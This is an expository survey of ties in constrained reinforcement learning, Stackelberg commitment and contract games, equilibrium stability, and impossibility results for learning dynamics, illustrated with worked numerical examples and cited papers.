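Ties are harder to avoid when an agent has to keep its average cost below a limit. Suppose action A has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, action B has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, and the average cost may be at most ½. The best policy is to choose A half the time.

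A common approach turns the limit into a price λ, called a **multiplier**, and lets the agent maximise reward − λ × (cost − ½). Action A is then worth 1 − λ/2 and B is worth λ/2. The agent always chooses A if λ is below 1 and always chooses B if λ is above 1. At λ = 1 the actions tie, and every mixture is worth ½, including "always A", which breaks the limit, and "always B", which earns nothing. **The right multiplier therefore does not tell the agent which policy to use.**

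Finding the multiplier also means minimising a maximum. The larger of 1 − λ/2 and λ/2 is smallest at λ = 1, where the two actions tie and their slopes are −½ and ½. A weighted average of these slopes is zero only if each has weight ½, and these weights are the probabilities with which the optimal policy takes the two actions.

The subgradient method raises λ when the agent exceeds the limit and lowers it when the agent stays below. If λ starts at 0 and changes by 0.1 × (cost − ½) each round, with ties going to A, the agent chooses A for 20 rounds, until λ reaches 1, and then alternates between A and B. After 1,000 rounds its average cost is 0.51, and the excess over ½ keeps shrinking. But if a developer stops training and deploys the latest policy, the agent will always choose A or always choose B.

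Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) show in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that this problem also arises in tasks with several states. In their example, an agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two outer locations and as much of the rest as possible in a central one. From the centre it has to move to an outer location, and from there it can stay or return. Tossing a fair coin for every move is optimal. Each outer location has a multiplier, and if both multipliers are 1, all policies tie. With any other multipliers, the agent's best policies can meet both requirements only if several of them tie.

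They also explain why such ties are to be expected. With fixed multipliers, an agent always has a deterministic best policy, but many constrained problems can only be solved by randomising. In those problems, a deterministic policy must tie with the randomised solution at the right multipliers.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by making the multipliers part of what the agent observes. During training, the agent learns a good policy for each value of the multipliers. After deployment, it keeps updating the multipliers and switches policies accordingly, so the multipliers record how far it has fallen short. They prove that the agent then meets every requirement in the long run with probability 1, provided that some policy exceeds every requirement and the agent can estimate its average rewards without bias. Its average reward differs from the optimum by at most an amount proportional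 to the step size.

In a simulation of the three-location task, no single run of ten moves met the requirement, but the average over all runs did. A standard method that adjusts the policy by small gradient steps while the multipliers change also switched policies, but with a long delay. One multiplier passed 1 after about 382,000 runs, and the policy changed only after about 390,000. In a larger task, the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, respectively. All 100 test runs of the new method, each 200,000 steps long, met these requirements.

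One can instead store all the policies from training and draw one at random, but this takes a lot of memory if each policy is a neural network. A small bonus for randomness would remove the tie but shift the optimum slightly.

Switching policies is suitable only for limits on a long-run average, because the agent may exceed the limit for a while and compensate later. An earlier, stricter method by Sootla and colleagues gives the agent a reward of minus infinity once it has used up its budget. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) also lets the agent observe a running record of its costs, but uses a bounded penalty. At each step, the agent's reward changes by the difference between a penalty function's values before and after the step. Over a run, these differences add up to the starting penalty minus the final penalty, which makes it possible to bound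 both the lost reward and the amount by which the agent exceeds its limit. For small changes in the record, the slope of the penalty function determines how much each unit of cost reduces the reward, as a multiplier does.

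## Leaders facing an indifferent follower

The cautious agent in the previous section prepares for the reply that hurts it most, which is the reply to expect from an opponent with exactly opposed interests. Other opponents pursue their own goals, some of which overlap with the agent's. In a **commitment game** (also called a Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg), one player, the leader, publicly commits to a policy. The other player, the follower, sees the policy and plays a best response to it. If the policy is mixed, the follower sees the probabilities but not the action the leader draws.

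If the follower has only one best response, the leader can predict it from the follower's payoffs. If two responses tie for best, the follower is indifferent between them, but the leader may do much worse under one than the other.

### A commitment worth 3.5 or 1.5

In each cell of this game, the leader's payoff comes first.

| | Follower: Left | Follower: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader: Up** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
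| **Leader: Down** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Up always earns the leader 1 more than Down. If both players moved at the same time, the leader would therefore play Up, the follower would play Left, and the leader would get 2. A leader that commits to Down gets 3, because the follower then plays Right. The leader can do better still by mixing. If the leader plays Up with probability *p*, the follower earns *p* from Left and 1 − *p* from Right. The leader earns 1 + *p* if the follower plays Left and 3 + *p* if it plays Right.

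| *p* | Follower's best response | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Right | 3 |
| 0.49 | Right | 3.49 |
| 0.5 | Left, Right or any mixture | 1.5 to 3.5 |
| 0.51 | Left | 1.51 |
| 1 | Left | 2 |

The leader wants to play Up as often as it can while the follower still plays Right. The limit is the even mix, where the follower is indifferent. A **strong Stackelberg equilibrium** assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, so the even mix is optimal and earns 3.5. A **weak Stackelberg equilibrium** assumes that the follower breaks ties against the leader, so the even mix earns only 1.5. The leader can still get as close to 3.5 as it likes by playing Up slightly less than half the time, but it can't reach 3.5. This game therefore has no weak equilibrium, because no commitment is optimal.

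A strong Stackelberg equilibrium, in which an indifferent follower chooses the reply the leader prefers, always exists. Best-response sets are upper hemicontinuous, so a reply that stays best along a convergent sequence of commitments is still best at the limit. The follower will choose that reply or one the leader likes even more, so the leader's payoff can jump up at the limit but not down. Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott (2025), in *Continuation-Adjusted Full-Support Indifference in a Feedback Stackelberg Attacker-Defender Attrition Game*, use this argument for a game in which successful attacks destroy assets over several periods. They also need a rule for choosing among the defender's optimal commitments, because these can give the attacker different payoffs, and the difference affects play in earlier periods. They choose a commitment that gives the attacker the least.

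### When both conventions give the same value

In the example, the optimistic and pessimistic values are both 3.5, although the leader can attain only the optimistic one. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004) showed in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* that the leader's possible equilibrium payoffs form an interval, which is a single number in generic games. In the published version, *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (2010), they report that the leader also does at least as well as in any Nash or correlated equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

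The values coincide because, in a generic game, any follower action that is ever a best response is the only best response to some commitment. Mixing a little of that commitment into the optimal one breaks the tie in the leader's favour and hardly changes the leader's payoff. In the example, Right is the only best response to Down, so the leader can play Down 2% of the time and the even mix otherwise, which gives *p* = 0.49.

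Suppose the follower gets 0 for Down-Right instead of 1. Right is then a best response only if the leader always plays Down, and even then it ties with Left. The optimistic value is 3, from always playing Down, and the pessimistic value is 2, from always playing Up. Any small change to the follower's new payoff makes the two values equal. If the payoff is 0.01, the follower strictly prefers Right when *p* is below about 0.0099, and both values are about 3.01. If it is −0.01, the follower always prefers Left, and both values are 2.

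### Why a mixed optimum is unstable

In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) study the leader's optimal commitment rather than its value. They call a commitment unstable if the follower has another best response to it that gives the leader strictly less. This differs from the stability of an equilibrium when players move simultaneously. They prove that, for almost all payoffs of both players, **the optimal commitment under favourable tie-breaking is unique and is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable**.

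The leader's policies divide into regions, one for each follower action, in which that action is a best response. In the example, Right's region runs from *p* = 0 to ½ and Left's from ½ to 1.

1. The regions depend only on the follower's payoffs, and each is a polytope with finitely many corners. While the follower's action stays the same, the leader's payoff is linear in its own probabilities, so it is highest at a corner.
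2. If the leader's payoffs come from a continuous distribution, the chance that two different corners give it exactly the same payoff is zero. The optimal commitment is therefore unique.
3. Suppose this commitment is mixed and only one reply is best. That reply stays best if the leader shifts a little probability in either direction between two actions that it uses. The commitment then lies in the middle of a line segment inside the region, so it cannot be a corner. A mixed optimum must therefore have at least two tied replies.
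4. The leader values two tied replies equally only if a particular weighted sum of its payoffs is exactly zero, which has probability zero. One of the replies is therefore worse for the leader, and the commitment is unstable.

When the leader commits to a pure strategy, two of the follower's replies tie only if they give the follower equal payoffs in that row. This also has probability zero when the follower's payoffs are random, so pure optima are stable.

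Von Stengel and Zamir show that the leader can get close to its optimistic value even if ties go against it. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns how much the leader loses from such ties when it plays the optimistic policy exactly. In the example, *p* = 0.499 guarantees the leader 3.499, while *p* = 0.5 could leave it with only 1.5.

Bulinski and colleagues also bound how often the possible loss is small. If the follower's payoffs are fixed and the leader's are uniformly random between −*W* and *W*, the probability that the optimum is mixed and the loss is at most *d* is no more than *d*/*W* times a constant that depends only on the numbers of actions. With the follower's payoffs from the example and *W* = 10, the optimum is mixed about 40% of the time, but the probability that it is mixed with a loss of 0.1 or less is below 1.4%. The bound is less informative in large games,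 because the proof adds up the probabilities over all corners and there can be very many.

Zero-sum games are an exception. When the follower is indifferent between replies, they all give the leader the same payoff, so a mixed optimum is stable. The even mix in Matching Pennies is one example.

### Defenders who cannot adjust freely

Instability does little harm if the leader can move slightly away from the tie. Researchers have relied on this remedy in security games, where a defender commits to a random patrol schedule and an attacker observes it and picks a target. Systems for Los Angeles airport and the US Federal Air Marshal Service used the strong equilibrium, which *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) calls the standard solution concept when the defender moves first.

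*On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) shows that the remedy can fail if the defender can protect targets only in certain groups. For example, an air marshal on a series of connecting flights cannot skip one of them. In one of the paper's games, a single patrol protects either targets 1, 2 and 3 together or target 4 alone.

| Target attacked | Attacker's payoff if unprotected, protected | Defender's payoff if unprotected, protected |
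|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| 2 | 2, −2 | 0, 100 |
| 3 | 3, −3 | −2, 2 |
| 4 | 4, −8 | −3, 30 |

If the patrol protects the first three targets half the time, the attacker expects 0 from each of them and −2 from target 4. The strong equilibrium assumes that the attacker chooses target 2, which gives the defender 50. But no other schedule makes target 2 a best response. If the three targets get slightly less protection, the attacker prefers target 3, and if they get slightly more, it prefers target 1. The defender gets about 0 in both cases. The defender does better by protecting them slightly more than 9/14 of the time, which makes target 4 the attacker's only best response and gives the defender almost 8.8.

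Guo and colleagues therefore recommend finding the targets that some schedule makes uniquely attractive and optimising over those alone. This takes about as long as computing a strong equilibrium. They also prove that the usual remedy works if the defender can leave any target out of a patrol and gives the attacked target some protection, because it can then protect that target slightly less without affecting the others.

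In simulations with 400 to 800 targets, the defender's strong equilibrium payoff was higher than it could secure by small adjustments in 18% to 38% of games, depending on the setting. In 4% to 14% of games, another commitment would have secured more. These rates probably overstate the problem, because the simulated payoffs were whole numbers between −5 and 5, which makes exact coincidences common. The failure in the table above depends on such a coincidence, since the attacker's payoffs from three targets all reach zero at the same schedule. Adding 0.01 to the attacker's payoffs from target 2 makes target 2 the attacker's only best choice at that schedule. If payoffs are continuously distributed, the probability that a target is sometimes tied for best but never uniquely best is zero.

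A near tie is almost as bad in practice as an exact one. Even with the extra 0.01, target 2 is worth at most 0.01 more to the attacker than the next-best target, so an attacker that misjudges its payoffs by slightly more than that may choose another target.

### Followers that are only nearly optimal

A **robust Stackelberg equilibrium** allows for mistakes by the follower. The leader assumes that the follower will choose whichever action is worst for the leader among those that give the follower a payoff less than δ below its maximum. Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, prove that an optimal commitment exists under this assumption for every δ above zero.

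In the game with Up and Down, the follower's payoff from Right exceeds its payoff from Left by 1 − 2*p*, where *p* is the probability that the leader plays Up. If δ = 0.1, the gap must be at least 0.1 to rule out Left, so the leader plays Up with probability 0.45 and gets 3.45. An action exactly δ below the best does not count as a possible reply. If it did, the leader would have to keep *p* strictly below 0.45, and there would be no optimal commitment, as in the weak equilibrium.

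The leader's loss from this protection depends on the **inducibility gap** Δ, the largest lead that the leader can give every follower action by choosing a suitable commitment for each. If δ is smaller than Δ and the leader's payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the loss is at most δ/Δ. The leader can stay within this bound by putting weight 1 − δ/Δ on the optimistic policy and weight δ/Δ on a policy that gives the desired reply a lead of Δ. The combined policy gives that reply a lead of at least δ. In the example, Δ = 1 because committing to Up gives Left a lead of 1 and committing to Down gives Right a lead of 1. With δ = 0.1, the leader puts weight 0.9 on the even mix and 0.1 on Down, which again gives *p* = 0.45.

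The leader's guaranteed payoff is 3.5 − δ/2 for δ up to 1. As soon as δ exceeds 1, the payoff drops from 3 to 2, because no commitment can then rule out Left and the leader does best by playing Up and expecting Left. Gan and colleagues prove that the payoff changes continuously with δ below the inducibility gap but may jump at or above it.

They also construct a game in which both the optimistic policy and the policy that is safest against every possible reply fall at least ¼ short of the best robust guarantee, on a scale from 0 to 1. Solving one linear program per follower action is enough to find a strong equilibrium, but finding a robust policy within 1/(2*n*) of the optimum is NP-hard, where *n* is the number of follower actions. The simple mixture above is quick to compute and often good enough when δ is much smaller than Δ.

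### Learning where the follower switches

A leader that does not know the follower's payoffs has to estimate where the follower switches. In the example, a leader that wrongly places this point at 0.51 and commits there gets 1.51 instead of 3.5. An error of the same size in the other direction lowers the leader's payoff by only 0.01. More data makes the error smaller, but the loss stays large if the error falls on the wrong side, so the leader should aim for the safe side.

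Gan and colleagues do this by treating estimation errors like a follower's mistakes. Their learner can try every pair of actions and observe both players' payoffs with noise, as developers can when they train agents together in a simulator and then deploy them separately. If every estimate is within ε of the truth, any true best reply appears at most 2ε worse than the best one in the estimated game, so the leader plays a robust policy with a margin slightly above 2ε. If the estimates in the example are accurate to 0.01, the leader can find such a policy when Right leads by a little over 0.04, and can therefore secure nearly 3.48. If the noise in each observation has a range of width 1, about 25,000 observations of each cell give 95% confidence that all four estimates of the follower's payoffs are this accurate.

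In general, a leader facing an exact best responder can get within ε of its optimistic value with a number of samples proportional to 1/ε², if ε is below the inducibility gap. But if the follower's mistakes can be as large as the gap, then for any number of samples there is a game in which every learning method has at least a one in three chance of falling ½ short of the best robust payoff. The guaranteed payoff jumps there, so an arbitrarily small error in estimating the follower's payoffs can matter.

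A leader may instead see only the follower's replies. In the example, it can halve the interval containing the switching point each round, so after ten rounds it knows the point to within 0.001. But a follower that looks ahead may lie. If it answers Left unless *p* is below 0.1, the leader will conclude that it switches at 0.1 and commit to slightly less, so the follower earns about 0.9 in every later round instead of 0.5.

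*Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that most methods for learning from a follower's replies assume that the follower ignores future rounds. Without this assumption, by a known pricing theorem, a seller who repeatedly faces the same patient buyer can do no better than to offer the best one-round price every time. The paper shows that pricing is unusual. In random games that meet its conditions, the probability that the leader can profit from learning approaches 1 as the number of possible follower types grows, provided the leader commits in advance to how it will use what it learns.

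### Contracts and agents that break ties for their employer

A contract is also a commitment, in which a principal who cannot see what an agent does promises payments that depend on the outcome. The agent picks the action with the highest expected payment minus cost. Suppose success is worth 1 to the principal, effort costs the agent 0.25 and always succeeds, and shirking costs nothing and always fails. If the principal pays 0.25 for success, the agent is indifferent between working and shirking. Most of the literature assumes that the agent then works, which leaves the principal with 0.75, but the principal gets nothing if the agent shirks.

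*Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues, 2025) replaces this assumption with one in which the agent takes the action that is worst for the principal among those within δ of the agent's best payoff. The paper cites AI agents that carry out complex tasks as one reason for studying contracts, but its model is not specific to AI. An agent may miss its best action because it cannot compute it or because it misreads the contract, and the principal may also be wrong about the agent's costs. With δ = 0.1, the principal in the example must pay 0.35 and keeps 0.65.

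If all rewards and costs are between 0 and 1, protection lowers the principal's payoff by at most 2√δ − δ, which is 0.19 for δ = 0.01. Unlike in general commitment games, this bound does not depend on an inducibility gap. To achieve the bound, the principal moves every payment a fraction √δ of the way towards its own reward from that outcome. The agent then receives a share of whatever the principal gains, so it would lose more than δ by choosing an action that is much worse for the principal. If the original payment in the example is 0.25 and δ = 0.01, the new payment is 0.325. A payment of 0.26 would be enough here, but the principal can use the formula without knowing which actions are nearly tied.

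The best robust contract is also easier to find than a robust policy in a general commitment game. Bacchiocchi and colleagues give an algorithm that solves a number of linear programs proportional to the cube of the number of actions. Learning such a contract from outcomes alone is slow. With two possible outcomes and a randomly drawn type of agent in each round, their bound on the average loss per round shrinks roughly like *T*^(−1/6) over *T* rounds, so making the bound ten times smaller takes a million times as many rounds. No method can do better than about *T*^(−1/4) in the worst case, by an earlier lower bound that also applies here.

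In another kind of robustness, the principal knows only some of the agent's possible actions and prepares for the worst case among the rest. *Optimal Robust Contract Design* (2024) compares favourable and unfavourable tie-breaking in this model and concludes that the choice is unimportant in the general case.

With several agents, the action the principal prefers from an indifferent agent can depend on what the others do, so that agent may not know which action the principal prefers. For such settings, *Multi-Agent Contract Design* (2023) rejects the usual assumption that agents break ties in the principal's favour. Its contracts specify payments and recommend an action to each agent.

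## Which equilibria survive small changes and learning

A leader facing an indifferent follower can break the tie by changing its strategy slightly. When players move at the same time, no single player controls the tie, so it matters whether an equilibrium survives a small disturbance. This could be a change in the payoffs, which modellers rarely know exactly, or a small departure from the equilibrium by learning agents, which may or may not return to it.

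### Small changes in payoffs

The correspondence from payoff tables to their sets of equilibria is upper hemicontinuous. Expected payoffs also vary continuously with the table, so the earlier limit argument for best responses applies. If payoff tables and their equilibria converge, the limit profile is an equilibrium of the limit table. A small change in payoffs therefore cannot create an equilibrium far from all the old ones.

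A small change in payoffs can destroy an equilibrium, so the map from payoffs to the set of equilibria is not lower hemicontinuous. In Nash's example of instability, both players get 1 at (Up, Left) and 0 otherwise. (Down, Right) is an equilibrium only because neither player's payoff changes if they deviate alone.

| Change in payoffs | Equilibria near (Down, Right) |
|---|---|
| None | (Down, Right) |
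| The row player gets 0.01 at (Up, Right) | None |
| Both players get 0.01 at (Down, Right) | (Down, Right), and a mixed one in which Up and Left each have probability 0.0099 |

The equilibrium at (Up, Left) is **strict**, meaning that each player's policy is its only best response. If every player's best action has a payoff *L* higher than its second-best action, the equilibrium survives any change of less than *L*/2 in each payoff. Here *L* is 1. Only pure equilibria can be strict, because a player who mixes has more than one best response.

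When payoffs change slightly, a mixed equilibrium can survive by shifting to slightly different probabilities. In Matching Pennies, raising player 1's payoff for two Heads from 1 to 2 moved the value of *q* at which player 1 is indifferent from 0.5 to 0.4. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1973 theorem by John Harsanyi which implies that fully mixed equilibria of generic games shift continuously as payoffs change. An equilibrium is called **essential** if every game with sufficiently similar payoffs has an equilibrium close to it. In a generic game, all equilibria are essential, and their number is finite and odd.

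### Counting equilibria with signs

The one-dimensional case shows why the number is odd. Let *f* be a continuous function from [0, 1] to itself, with *f*(0) above 0 and *f*(1) below 1. The graph of *f* starts above the diagonal and ends below it. Each fixed point counts as +1 if the graph crosses the diagonal downwards there, −1 if it crosses upwards, and 0 if it only touches. The total is always +1, so if every fixed point is a crossing, the number of fixed points is odd. Shifting the graph slightly moves a crossing, but it can remove a touching point or split it into two crossings with opposite signs.

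The **index** extends this count to the equilibria of any finite game. In the game above, (Up, Left) has index +1. (Down, Right) has index 0 because, as the table shows, one small change removes it and another replaces it with a strict equilibrium of index +1 and a mixed one of index −1.

### From stable points to stable sets

In some games no single equilibrium is essential. Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens published this example in 1986.

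| | Column: A | Column: B | Column: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: A** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Row: B** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Row: C** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

The game has six pure equilibria: (A, A), (A, C), (B, C), (B, B), (C, B) and (C, A). Each differs from the next, and the last from the first, in only one player's action. The two actions give that player the same payoff, and every mixture of them is also an equilibrium. The equilibria therefore form a closed loop of six line segments in the four-dimensional space of mixed profiles.

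Suppose the column player gets an extra 0.01 for choosing A, whatever the row player does, and the row player gets an extra 0.01 at (C, A). Then A is the column player's only best action, C is the row player's only best reply to it, and (C, A) is the only equilibrium. Swapping the players' roles in this change makes (A, C) the only equilibrium instead. No point of the loop is close to both equilibria, but by upper hemicontinuity, every game with nearby payoffs has some equilibrium close to the loop.

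Kohlberg and Mertens therefore defined stability for sets of equilibria. The equilibria of any finite game form finitely many connected sets, called components, each with an index. The indices again add up to +1, so at least one is nonzero. A component with a nonzero index cannot disappear when payoffs change slightly, and *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* (2025) uses this as its definition of an essential component.

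A **hyperstable** set must survive small payoff changes in the game itself and in every game obtained by adding duplicate strategies, such as a mixture of existing actions listed as a separate action. *Robust Equilibria in Generic Extensive-Form Games* (2024) characterises the hyperstable components of generic sequential games by their index. Kohlberg and Mertens define a stable set as a minimal set that survives small mistakes by the players, rather than small payoff changes. Mertens later replaced minimality with a form of connectedness. *On Sustainable Equilibria* (2020) recounts that every component with a nonzero index contains a set that is stable in Mertens's sense.

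### Why learning leaves mixed equilibria

In a mixed equilibrium, a player that drifts to another mixture of its tied actions earns the same payoff, so it has no incentive to return. The drift changes the other players' payoffs, however, and their reactions can push play further from the equilibrium.

In the **replicator dynamics**, a standard continuous-time model of learning, an action's probability changes at a rate equal to that probability times the difference between the action's payoff and the player's average payoff. In Matching Pennies, player 1's probability *p* of Head rises when *q* is above ½, and player 2's probability *q* falls when *p* is above ½. The product *p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*) never changes, so play circles the equilibrium. If play starts at *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.5, *p* swings between 0.6 and 0.4 forever. With discrete steps of a fixed size, play spirals outwards.

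The same thing happens in a wider family called **follow-the-regularised-leader**. Each player adds up what every action would have earned so far and picks the mixture that maximises this total minus a penalty, which discourages abrupt changes. One such penalty gives the replicator dynamics. An action's score grows at a rate that depends only on the other players' policies, not on the player's own scores. A set of nearby starting points therefore keeps its volume as it moves through the space of score differences, so it cannot shrink to a mixed equilibrium. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues proved in 2020 that mixed equilibria do not attract all nearby play under this kind of learning. Strict equilibria can still attract all nearby play, because the score differences grow without limit as play approaches them.

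In the coordination game, play usually leaves the mixed equilibrium altogether. This is typical of potential games, where a single function, the potential, captures every player's gain from deviating. Piliouras and colleagues start from the fact that the potential is linear in each player's own probabilities, so it has no curvature when only one player's probabilities change. Its curvatures in a full set of perpendicular directions therefore add up to zero. Unless the curvature is zero in every direction, the potential curves up in some directions and down in others, so the equilibrium is a saddle point.

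The equilibrium condition can hold whether incentives pull players toward the equilibrium or push them away from it. If every payoff is multiplied by −1, an equilibrium in which all players use all their actions remains an equilibrium, because they are still indifferent among those actions. For example, Ann and Bob can both toss fair coins in equilibrium whether they want to meet or avoid each other.

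Some learning methods do reach mixed equilibria. Continuous fictitious play does so in zero-sum games. In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) list several newer methods that do too, including optimistic mirror descent, which uses the latest payoffs to predict the next one. They also note that time averages can behave well while play itself cycles or becomes chaotic.

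Play can also move away from pure equilibria that depend on ties. If the replicator dynamics starts near (Down, Right), with Up and Left each at 1%, both probabilities rise. Up's advantage is only as large as the probability of Left, so reaching 50% takes about 103 units of time, compared with 4.6 under a constant advantage of 1.

This affects a well-known efficiency guarantee for congestion games, in which agents choose resources, such as roads, whose costs rise with use. If costs are linear with non-negative coefficients, the total cost at equilibrium is at most 2.5 times the lowest possible total. Piliouras and colleagues show that the textbook games behind this worst case make agents exactly indifferent between the bad equilibrium and a better alternative. In one of these games, with three players, the bad equilibrium maximises the potential that learning reduces, so play moves away from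 it. The bound of 2.5 is still correct, but it is a poor predictor of where such agents will end up.

### What can be predicted from preferences alone

If mixed equilibria do not attract learners, a region of strategy profiles may describe the learners' long-run behaviour better than a single profile. Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning*, ask how much of this behaviour depends only on which deviations are profitable, not on how profitable they are.

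They draw an arrow between two pure profiles when one player can move from the first to the second without loss. A tie gives arrows in both directions. A set of pure profiles is *closed under better replies* if no arrow leaves it. For follow-the-regularised-leader, they prove the following:

- If a region is stable, meaning that play starting near it stays near it, no player can strictly gain by deviating from a pure profile in the region to one outside it.
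- Suppose each player is restricted to a subset of its actions. If the resulting set of profiles is closed under better replies, the region of all mixtures over it is stable and attracts nearby play. In games without ties, the converse also holds.
- For other sets of profiles, preferences are not enough. In one game with three players and two actions each, no profitable deviation leads out of a certain set, yet play can start arbitrarily close to its region of mixtures and drift away.

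The pure profiles in this last game are the corners of a cube. The set contains every corner except one on the bottom face, and its region of mixtures consists of the three faces that do not touch the missing corner. At the corner directly above the missing one, the third player prefers to stay on the top face. At the other three top corners, the third player can gain by moving down to a corner in the set. Near the centre of the top face, where the other two players mix, these gains outweigh the loss, so the third player moves towards the bottom face and play leaves the region. The sizes of the payoffs matter here because the third player averages over the others' actions.

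Abbadi and colleagues therefore add a condition on payoffs. For each profile *b* in the set and each profile *a* outside it, they add up every player's gain from switching alone from its action in *b* to its action in *a*. If the sum is negative for every such pair, the region attracts nearby play under the replicator dynamics and similar dynamics. For the replicator dynamics, the sums may also be zero if the set is closed under better replies.

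Shapley's game, in which fictitious play cycles through six pairs of actions, meets the weaker condition, so the cycle attracts nearby play. At (1, 1), for example, player 1 would lose 1 by switching to action 3 and player 2 would gain 1 by switching to action 2, so the two changes for the outside profile (3, 2) sum to zero.

These results matter to designers who know which outcomes agents should prefer but have to express those preferences as numerical rewards. Abbadi and colleagues show four games that have identical arrows and differ in only one payoff, yet learning leads to different results.

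### The impossibility theorem

One might still hope for some other learning rule that converges to equilibrium in every game. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, prove that this is impossible if convergence is defined strictly enough. They consider any continuous, deterministic rule that moves the players' mixed policies and leaves every equilibrium where it is. They call it Nash-convergent if there is a continuous function *V* such that:

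- *V* falls along every path as long as play is not at an equilibrium;
- *V* is constant on each connected set of equilibria.

**The game of Kohlberg and Mertens has no Nash-convergent rule.** The proof uses an invariant called the Conley index, but one can see the idea by following a loop:

1. Suppose such a *V* existed. It would be lowest on the loop of equilibria, because everywhere else it can still fall. For any thin tube around the loop, all paths would then be inside the tube after some finite time.
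2. The space of mixed profiles has no holes, so one can shrink a copy of the loop to a point within it. The shrinking copy sweeps out a surface.
3. Now let the learning rule move this surface until all of it is inside the tube. The edge of the surface stays in place, since it consists of equilibria. The moved surface therefore shows how to shrink the loop to a point without leaving the tube.
4. This is impossible, because the tube is a ring.

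In 2003, Stefano Demichelis and Klaus Ritzberger proved, for a broad class of dynamics, that a component of equilibria can attract all nearby play only if its index equals its Euler characteristic. The loop's Euler characteristic is its corners minus its edges, 6 − 6 = 0, but its index is +1 because it is the game's only component, so it cannot attract all nearby play under these dynamics. *M Equilibrium* (2018) recounts a related prediction by Andrew McLennan that people who play this game will not settle into repeating any one of its equilibria.

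The theorem rules out robust convergence, but it does not imply that some path never reaches an equilibrium. Suppose every profile moves straight towards (A, A) and stops if it meets an equilibrium. Every path then ends at an equilibrium, so the 2023 paper's informal summary, that any dynamics must fail from certain starting points, is stronger than what it proves. But a path that starts right next to (B, B), itself an equilibrium, travels all the way to (A, A), and *V* would have to be equal at these two equilibria yet fall along the path between them. Tiny nudges along the loop could also carry play from (A, A) back to (B, B), from where it would set off again.

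Milionis and colleagues also extend the theorem to approximate equilibria. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the profiles at which no player can gain more than ε still form a thickened ring for ε up to at least 0.09. If all of these profiles must stay in place, the same argument applies. It also applies to all games with sufficiently similar payoffs, which form a set of positive measure, so this version does not need exact ties. However, it requires players to ignore gains of up to ε, and a learner that follows every small gain would not do this. Neither version covers random rules. For example, players who jump to random profiles and stop at an approximate equilibrium will eventually reach one, though it may take exponentially long.

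### Games without exceptional ties

The exact theorem requires a degenerate game. A two-player game is nondegenerate if no mixed policy that uses *k* actions has more than *k* pure best responses. The Kohlberg–Mertens game is degenerate because B alone has three pure best responses. In a nondegenerate game the equilibria are isolated, so we can choose one and let every profile move straight towards it, stopping at any other equilibrium on the way. The distance to the chosen equilibrium serves as *V*.

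This is hardly a model of learning, because the players must already know the equilibrium. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) distinguishes the notions of convergence involved.

| Notion | Requirement | Does such a rule exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Nash convergence | Every path converges to an equilibrium | In every game |
| Uniform convergence | Also, some *V* falls along every path outside the equilibria | In every game |
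| Global convergence | Also, equilibria stay in place and *V* is constant on each connected set of them | In nondegenerate games, but not in the Kohlberg–Mertens game |

A further requirement is that the players can compute each step in polynomial time, although the number of steps may be exponential. If the straight-line rule met this requirement, it would imply P = PPAD, which would mean that equilibria are easy to compute. The reason is that the direction of movement at a single profile determines a line that contains an equilibrium, and finding an equilibrium on a given line takes polynomial time.

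A second rule moves toward different equilibria in different regions. If the game has only one equilibrium, the rule points straight at it. Otherwise, from almost all profiles, it points slightly to the side of every equilibrium. The direction from one random profile would therefore show whether the game has more than one equilibrium. Deciding this is NP-hard, so a fast way to compute the rule would give fast randomised algorithms for all problems in NP.

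Biggar and colleagues also prove more generally that if a convergent rule and its function *V* were both quick to compute for every game, PPAD would equal CLS, a class that most researchers believe is smaller. They conjecture that a quickly computable convergent rule for all games would imply P = PPAD even without a computable *V*. This remains open. They show that one can't expect to prove it just by querying such a rule for its next step at a few profiles, because someone who knows the equilibrium could answer with small steps that the questioner could have calculated alone, and some convergent rule would still fit all the answers.

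So the limits for nondegenerate games depend on unproved assumptions about computation, but a limit that Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 does not. They showed that certain learning rules in which players know only their own payoffs cannot always reach equilibrium, even in games with a single equilibrium.

### Are ties too rare to matter?

A common reply to examples such as the Kohlberg–Mertens game is that exact payoff ties have probability zero. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) gives this reply some support by analyzing random games without ties in which the number of players is large compared with the number of actions. About 63% of large random games have a pure equilibrium. In all but an exponentially small fraction of those, best-response moves can lead from any profile that is not a pure equilibrium to every pure equilibrium.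 Players then reach one with probability 1 by following a simple rule in which each player, in every round, repeats its action with some fixed probability and otherwise plays a best response to the last round. The results do not cover games with ties or bound how long this takes, and random games may not resemble games that people design.

The reply also does not affect several results. Ties in a mixed equilibrium do not require special payoffs, so learning fails to settle at such an equilibrium in generic games too. The theorem on approximate equilibria covers a set of games with positive measure.

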